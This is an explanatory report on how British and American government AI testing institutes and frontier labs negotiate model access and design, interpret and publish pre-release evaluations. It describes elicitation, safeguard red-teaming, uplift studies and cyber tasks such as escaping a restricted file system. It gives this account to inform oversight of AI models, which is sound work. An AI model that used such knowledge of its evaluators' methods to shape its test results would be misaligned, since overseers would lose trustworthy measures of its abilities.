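# How government AI testing institutes and frontier labs develop evaluations together, and who controls them

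## The institutes, the labs and the points of control

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before public release. These models belong to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither government body can order a lab to hand over a model, so testing depends on the labs' agreement. In some projects, officials and company researchers have also built tests or protective measures together. This joint work lets governments examine models they could not otherwise reach, and it also gives the companies some say in how their own models are examined.

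### What an evaluation is

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work, using tasks, conditions and scoring set in advance. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or a classifier, which is a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and check whether it writes a working attack. A low score means little unless the tester tried hard to get a high one, so much of the work is elicitation, which means using prompts and tools to bring out the model's full ability. Testers therefore prefer a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

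In a safeguard test, red-teamers (people who try to make a system fail or cause harm) attack a model's protections while they are switched on. They might spend a week rewording a forbidden request until the model answers or they give up.

A human-uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might ask forty novices to plan a laboratory procedure, give twenty of them the model and the others only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing who used the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' grades. In a November 2024 review of its first year, the UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, likened these studies to randomised controlled trials. It combined them with red-teaming by threat experts and automated sets of hundreds of questions because, it said, no single test gives a full view of a model's risks.

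A model's capability cannot be inferred from the strength of its safeguards, or the reverse. A model with dangerous abilities may be hard to misuse because its safeguards hold, and one that answers every forbidden question may get the answers wrong. The two are easily confused, as in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI) that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested the capability of about 30 frontier models, which averaged roughly 50% accuracy, with the best reaching about 67%. The test also produced a finding about safeguards, because models answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, described the aim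 partly as measuring how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy alone does not measure this, since a novice may be unable to use a correct answer.

### The UK institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Bletchley Park hosted the first international AI safety summit, as the next step after its Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department argued for a public body because the companies that made the strongest systems conducted most evaluations of them internally, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results.

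The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also specified that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. A year later, after evaluating 16 models, the institute's staff wrote that their tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'"

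On 14 February 2025 the body became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a written statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the new name better described what the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and discrimination, among four early priorities for evaluation. The change narrowed the remit at least on paper, though the staff may already have spent most of their time on security.

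In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported a further change, the AI Security Institute's organisational move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. It may therefore later have to judge safeguards it helped to build.

### The US institute

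The American body, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), also dates from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI created it to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards.

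In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", chiefly cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Its duties included representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same office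 tests American companies' models and argues against foreign rules for their technology. The UK institute's founding paper does not give it a duty to oppose foreign regulation.

The second change of name followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explains in *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 change, this one hardly affected the mission. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term already appears in the centre's technical work. Its draft guidance on uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February,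 is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026).

| Country | Name of the institute | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | autumn 2026 |

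### Whether either institute licenses models

Neither government set up its institute as a regulator that must approve a model before release, and Britain's still has no such role. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), reported on 18 November that the institute is not a regulator and works through voluntary cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. By November 2024 the government had announced plans to give the institute a basis in statute. Two years later the committee found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and ministers seem in no hurry to create one. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests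 of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that if Britain regulated alone, it might lose access to technology that other countries develop.

The American arrangement is less clear-cut, though there is little doubt about the law. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to models with strong cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not name CAISI, which also had no statute of its own that summer. A House committee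 had only just advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Practice may have moved ahead of the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress for a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they are right, American labs already wait for a kind of permission, but it comes from the White House and the security agencies rather than the testing institute, and no licensing statute supports it. It is uncertain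 how far that distinction protects the institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Why the labs and the governments work together

The lab and the institute each have something the other lacks. The lab has the unreleased model, knows how it was trained and what its safeguards consist of, and can supply a version without them. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It noted that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models that an outsider with an ordinary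 customer account could not have tested.

Governments hold classified knowledge that some evaluations require. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and which mistakes ruin the attempt, and the people who know this best are often not allowed to tell a company. The British institute's founding paper even argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". The American agreements follow the same reasoning. They support testing in classified environments, and experts from several agencies give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

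Governments also have a public mandate. A lab has a commercial interest in reporting that its own model is safe, while an institute answers to ministers or a president. The UK paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Labs benefit from a more credible report, and they can repair the faults that testers find before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that testers found dozens of such faults in the British case.

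Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without asking the developer. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the lab's cooperation. Institutes and labs often set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that is usually not legally binding.

### Four points of control

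Whether a joint test is independent depends on who controls certain decisions, which can be split between the parties. A point of control is a decision that one party can make or block. The same four appear in every arrangement between a lab and an institute.

*Access* is the decision about which model and version the testers get, for how long, and with what information. The lab formally makes this decision, but others can put pressure on the lab. Politico reported, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that evaluations of the latest models were under way, "following work with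 leading AI developers and the US Government".

*Design* covers the choice of risk, the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring. Different parties can control different parts of a single test's design. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry as the field, and experts working for Scale curated the questions. Scale keeps the questions held out, meaning the developers of the tested models have never seen them.

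*Interpretation* is deciding what a score means, and in particular whether it crosses a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a company or government has said it will act. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark that the agency helps build. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this arrangement leaves outsiders unable to catch errors.

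*Publication* is the decision about what outsiders can read, and when. Some secrecy is unavoidable. The UK institute has said from early on that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

A hypothetical test shows how much these decisions can affect an evaluation even when every score is correct. Suppose an institute runs a lab's new model on 100 hacking tasks, 60 routine and 40 hard.

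An institute's results depend on which version of the model the lab supplies. If the lab supplies the version it intends to sell, which refuses many requests, the model completes 12 tasks. This measures what an ordinary customer could do on release day. If the lab supplies a version without refusals, the model completes 56 tasks, which measures what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. An institute that receives only the version intended for sale will never learn the second number.

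The model scored 56% by completing 48 of the 60 routine tasks and 8 of the 40 hard ones. Its score would have been 80% if the designers had written only the routine tasks and 20% if they had written only the hard ones. More attempts per task might raise either figure.

Suppose next that the lab's previous model completed 28 of the same 100 tasks, and that a team of human professionals completed 70. From the same score, one reader could conclude that the new model remains well short of professionals, and another that ability has doubled in a generation. The lab must add extra safeguards if the threshold for them is 50, but not if it is 60.

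The last step is writing the public summary. The institute may leave out the unrestricted version's results because it considers them too sensitive to print, perhaps for good reasons. The public then reads that the model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, which is true, but a reader who knew only that would badly misjudge what the model can do.

An institute's independence is a concern when the lab supplies the model, suggests some of the tasks, comments on the draft and can withdraw from the next round. The lab then has several chances to soften a result without changing a score, and an institute that depends on the lab's goodwill has a reason to allow this.

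## What the testing agreements give each side

Labs and governments have set out the terms of access in political pledges, memoranda of understanding and, since June 2026, a US executive order. The governments have published some of these texts in full and described others only in press releases. None of the published texts gives an institute a legally enforceable right to access a model.

### The British pledges of 2023

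In June 2023, some months before the UK institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The public knows of this commitment from the speech, not from a signed document. The wording was loose enough that a lab could claim to have provided priority access by giving officials a model on the day of release, with more technical help than a customer gets.

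At first the labs gave less access than the speech had suggested. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs were not letting the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. The company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes working with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but does not say whether those tests came before release. Access improved late in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested a model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI before their public release.

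### The American agreements of August 2024

The first American agreements were more definite about timing. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The companies and the institute would also research together how to measure and reduce risks.

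In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with the UK institute. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum, signed earlier in 2024, under which the two governments would together develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff. A lab that signed with the US institute could therefore expect British officials to see at least some of what that institute found.

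NIST published an announcement but not the memoranda. The announcement does not specify which models count as major, how long before release the institute receives them, what happens if a company declines to send one, or whether any clause is binding. Memoranda of this kind are usually not binding, but individual clauses can be, most often those on confidentiality.

### Three British memoranda of 2025

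In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the UK institute's parent department, published a memorandum with each of the three labs that Sunak had named. The memoranda are mostly about economic growth and public services, and each has a few lines about the institute.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was published on the day the institute took its present name. In it, Anthropic and the department agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, but it has no clause on access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has no such clause either, and under its weaker wording, OpenAI's partnership with the institute "may" grow to include a programme for sharing technical information.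 Of the three, only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) covers access, with the company agreeing to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| For the institute | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Possible information-sharing programme and safety research | Priority technical access, joint research, fuller exchange of technical information |
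| For the rest of government | Work on AI tools for public services; data on how people use its models | Help with using AI in government; possible part in building infrastructure | Possible engineering help; priority access for British scientists to its research tools |
| Duration | No term given | No term given | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |

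Google DeepMind's clause is the strongest of the three, but the memorandum does not define technical access or give a number of days. It also does not specify that the institute will get models before release or without their safeguards. It keeps "priority" from Sunak's phrase "early or priority" but drops "early".

The government explicitly promises the labs very little and mostly offers them opportunities. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's chosen sites for data centres, and Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. This put DSIT in an awkward position, because it was responsible for the body that tested these companies' models while also hoping for their investment and their help with public services. The DSIT memorandum with Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company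 in competitions for government contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in procurement. The two earlier memoranda each have one short sentence on future procurement. None of the memoranda has a clause separating the institute's testing from the department's commercial interests.

All three memoranda also state that they do not affect any binding agreements between the parties. This is a standard clause and may not refer to any particular agreement. But the UK institute was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in these years, and the published memoranda with those companies do not cover access, so the working terms must be set elsewhere, possibly in unpublished contracts or an understanding between staff.

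There may be a second memorandum with Google DeepMind. On the day DSIT published its text, Isaac and Larter described a new memorandum with the institute "focused on foundational security and safety research". They say the company will share its proprietary models, data and ideas, and publish joint reports with the institute. The research includes monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying the effects of AI on users' wellbeing. Little of this is in the text on the government's website, which covers subjects from school tutoring to weather forecasting and gives security one paragraph. Isaac and Larter may instead have been describing that paragraph generously.

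### The American agreements of May 2026

By the time CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, officials had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST attributed the changes to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, and to the commerce secretary's directions to CAISI. It did not name the companies whose terms had changed, but a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

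NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements both include testing before and after release. In 2024 NIST also wrote about safety research and feedback given jointly with the UK institute. In 2026 it wrote about national security, listed among the agreements' purposes a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention the UK institute. The labs' main concession therefore seems to have stayed the same while the government's use for it changed, although comparing press releases can't show which clauses officials rewrote.

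According to NIST's description, the 2026 agreements give the labs information from the government, findings they can use to improve their products, and a single office to deal with on testing. That office cannot require a company to fix a fault found in testing, and NIST's announcement describes the resulting improvements as voluntary.

Not every large developer had signed. In late June 2026, Meta still had no agreement, and the White House was pressing it to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

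NIST released no text with either announcement, and the government does not appear to have published any of the five American agreements elsewhere. Their confidentiality terms are unknown, but two federal laws apply regardless. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but one of its exemptions allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency answering a request for these agreements might well black out the important clauses. Neither law settles important questions such as whether a lab may read a report before publication and ask for cuts.

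### What access means in practice

No published agreement entitles either institute to a version of a model without safeguards. NIST writes that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they do not. Test results from a model with reduced safeguards are harder to interpret than results from one with none, because a refusal may hide an ability the testers were looking for.

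The American agreements support testing in classified settings. This can make faults harder for the lab to fix, because its staff may lack the clearance to hear which answers worried the testers and why.

Testers have less time than either side's announcements suggest. The published British texts and the two NIST announcements set no minimum testing period. The only testing period given in any public instrument is the American order's window of up to 30 days, which is a maximum and applies to one class of models. An institute can run several hundred automated questions in a day, but a human-uplift study needs volunteers, supervised sessions and expert graders, and a team that has ten days with a model will probably not finish one. A lab that shortens the window therefore influences which tests are run, even if it never discusses them with the institute.

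The public texts also leave out several things that a thorough examiner would want. None of the British memoranda commits the lab to sharing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Without them, testers can only send questions to a system that the lab runs, and cannot retrain the model to see how it behaves with its safeguards removed. The memoranda also don't commit the lab to describing the training data or guaranteeing that the model being tested is the one it will release. Isaac and Larter mention sharing data with the institute but do not specify which data. Labs may well provide some of these things in practice, but they would be doing so voluntarily and could stop.

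### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a separate way for the government to access the same models, for cyber capabilities only. Section 3 gave the lead to the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It gave the agencies 60 days to act. The Commerce Department, which holds the testing agreements with the labs, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

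Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out or assist cyber-attacks, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own result. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, pointed out that companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard.

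The second step is designation. A developer with a model in training can ask the government whether the model qualifies. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The NSA also helps set the threshold, a double role that the Federation of American Scientists has criticised.

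If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts from that date, which is earlier than the public release. News reports have often described the period as 30 days before public release, as AFP did in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). If a lab planned to give a model to a few banks and hospitals on 1 November and sell it to the public on 1 December, the government could get access from 2 October, two months before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that handed over its model on 30 October would also comply with the order.

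The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to help organisations that run important infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a similar tool. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that there are no published criteria for who counts as trusted. Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, and a lab that joins gives up part of its control over who gets it.

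In exchange, the order offers to protect the lab's secrets by making access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still to be negotiated and advised developers to examine them before joining. The order's closing provisions deny everyone any right enforceable against the government, so a lab that wanted a firm guarantee would need a contract.

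The last of these clauses rules out compulsory licensing, but it covers only section 3 and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. That limit mattered within weeks. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI complied, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which quotes the memo from The Information.

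The lists of early users are the subject of a similar dispute. CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programmes, a decision the companies used to make alone. The White House called participation "voluntary", and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that CNBC's sources disagreed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, gave what seems the fairest description when she called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The order doesn't oblige a lab to submit a model, but a lab that declines faces an administration that has already used export controls to get a model off the market.

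### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, adds that talks with the industry about next steps had begun. The White House did not release the document. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them.

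On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended that meeting or were told about it. By their account, the framework covers the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and exempts open-weight ones. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The framework may not have been quite finished. 高 reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and that no single department or official was responsible for dealing with the companies. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and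 the commerce secretary shared the lead.

The obvious justification for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones and that American developers of open models compete with Chinese developers. AFP thought competition with China was the likely motive. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model if testers find something alarming after release, as Anthropic did in June. If testing before release is useful at all, it should be useful for open models, at least those that come near the threshold.

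Secrecy also affects companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. They argued that the largest labs had seen the rules for review, while smaller and open-source developers, whom the White House had mostly left out of the preview, had to guess at them. This complaint is stronger than the exemption makes it seem, because a small company considering building a closed model would need to know what the review would involve.

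The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is also no public list of participants. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The published order therefore remains the best evidence of the terms, but it does not show how many days the labs have agreed to, what protection they obtained for their secrets, or what the government does when a model performs alarmingly well.

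### The request that American agencies go first

The most important change for the UK institute in 2026 was the White House's request that American agencies examine new models first. Politico reported the request on 24 September and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the labs concerned. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also presented the framework to the companies. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

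A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were protected before labs shared a model with partners abroad, and the second reason was "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was recent, because two years earlier the American institute had promised the same two companies feedback that it would prepare with the British. As recently as September 2025, the two governments had agreed to advance the partnership between their institutes in a technology deal, published by the White House as the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the United Kingdom. The clause on the partnership covers measurement, standards, staff exchanges and a better understanding of the most advanced models. It does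 not mention access to those models before release, apparently because neither government thought it needed to.

The labs said little. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither answered Reuters in time for its first report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. There is no public evidence that either lab objected, or that OpenAI had a finished model to withhold at the time.

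Accounts differ on whether this was a request or an instruction. Stan writes that the White House "asked", while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it "ordered". The public record contains no legal order directed at the UK institute's access. But Bloomberg had reported that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which Anthropic would almost certainly have remembered. The request also resembled the order's sequence, in which the government sees a covered model before other trusted partners do. It may have been an application of the secret framework, but outsiders cannot check.

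The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relayed the news that American developers could again give the British government early access without going against the administration's wishes. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the labs whose unreleased models the institute could test again. The latest official statement is the Cabinet Office's confirmation on 12 October that evaluations were under way.

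Britain's own agreements did not help it during the dispute. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no access clause for the companies to break. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is not binding and does not specify what the company should do if its own government objects. The same memorandum commits Google DeepMind to support the technology deal between the two countries, but that deal does not cover this situation either. Britain regained access because a minister persuaded the White House. None of the reports mentions a written undertaking, so the administration could make the same request before the next release.

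## Who designs the tests

The best public record of who designed the tests dates from autumn 2024, when the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October. On 19 November the institutes published a summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. The model and its scores are long out of date, but the report explains the institutes' choices in unusual detail.

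The evaluation was a fairly loose collaboration. According to the technical report, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) each ran their own tests and helped each other with method and interpretation. They took their tasks from public benchmarks, their own staff and outside experts. Anthropic gave them access and received their initial findings before the release.

### Choosing the threat

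The institutes tested four domains: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Eight months earlier, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had listed similar priorities: chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not pick the subjects specially for these tests. The labs had some say in the general agenda, because the institute had narrowed it after "engagement across industry and academia", but the paper does not describe what the companies asked for at that stage.

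UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains the institute's reasoning more fully. The institute looked for the dangers with the greatest potential for harm, and favoured those where government has special expertise or where nobody else was doing the work. Staff then tried to trace how a model's ability could lead to actual harm, and to base tests on the steps involved. If they were worried about inexperienced attackers, for example, the test prompts should resemble what a novice would write, and might come from recorded sessions with real novices. This work was unfinished and often needed secret information about attackers. Outsiders can therefore see the list of dangers but little of the reasoning behind the choice of a particular task.

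The institute also chooses which models to test, estimating their risk from the computing power used to train them and how widely available they will be. A lab can prevent a test by withholding the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time an Anthropic model had gone without the institute's pre-release testing.

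### Writing the tasks

The American institute relied on public benchmarks in 2024. Its cyber test was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from professional hacking competitions, in which the contestant must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. For biology, it used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical research work such as reading DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. For AI development, it used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which a model must improve another machine-learning system.

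Even when the institute used public benchmarks, it made many design decisions itself, and the resulting tests were not quite the same as the originals. Staff fixed bugs in some of the Cybench challenges. They dropped four of MLAgentBench's 13 tasks because these came with little or no starting code, rewrote the instructions for the rest, and added scripts that let the model check the format of its answer.

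The British institute wrote most of its own cyber tasks. Of the 47 tasks, 15 came from a public student competition, and experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32, which were private. One task required the model to break out of a restricted part of a computer's file system, and another required it to forge a security certificate. The people who wrote or adapted each task proposed a difficulty rating, and a cybersecurity researcher on the staff adjusted the ratings for consistency. The scale ran from no skill to a well-resourced nation state. Most of the tasks were at the two lowest working levels, "technical non-expert" and "cybersecurity apprentice", and none was above "expert".

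The mix included public tasks because they come with records of how human competitors did, which helps in judging difficulty. It included private tasks because they can represent a particular kind of misuse and are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data, where it could have learned the answers, a problem testers call contamination. The British institute looked for contamination by comparing the two groups and found that the model did slightly worse on private tasks. Contamination would produce this result, but the institute warned that the comparison was highly uncertain. With 15 tasks in one group and 32 in the other, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it) is roughly 15 percentage points. The model would have had to do about 30 points worse on the private tasks before anyone could confidently rule out chance.

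### Elicitation

Both institutes followed the same routine to bring out the model's ability. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks, read the transcripts, and corrected any prompt or software that was holding the model back before they ran the full test. They kept the practice tasks separate because tuning prompts on the real tasks produces a score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

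For the hacking and programming tasks, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated computer and put the result in the next prompt. In the American cyber tests, this loop continued until the model found the flag or had produced 100 messages.

The choice of tools could change whether a model outperformed human experts. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, the American institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology software, since the experts had also used tools. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts with these tools, but much worse than them without the tools.

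Testers also decide how much effort a model may spend on each task. In 2024 the American testers found that halving the limit to 50 messages lowered the model's score on Cybench by less than one percentage point, and took this as a sign that a higher limit would have added little. Later models did benefit from higher limits. The Decoder reported that in the British cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, testers allowed 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still rising at that limit. A lower limit would therefore have made the model look less capable. On a simulated 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take human experts about 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

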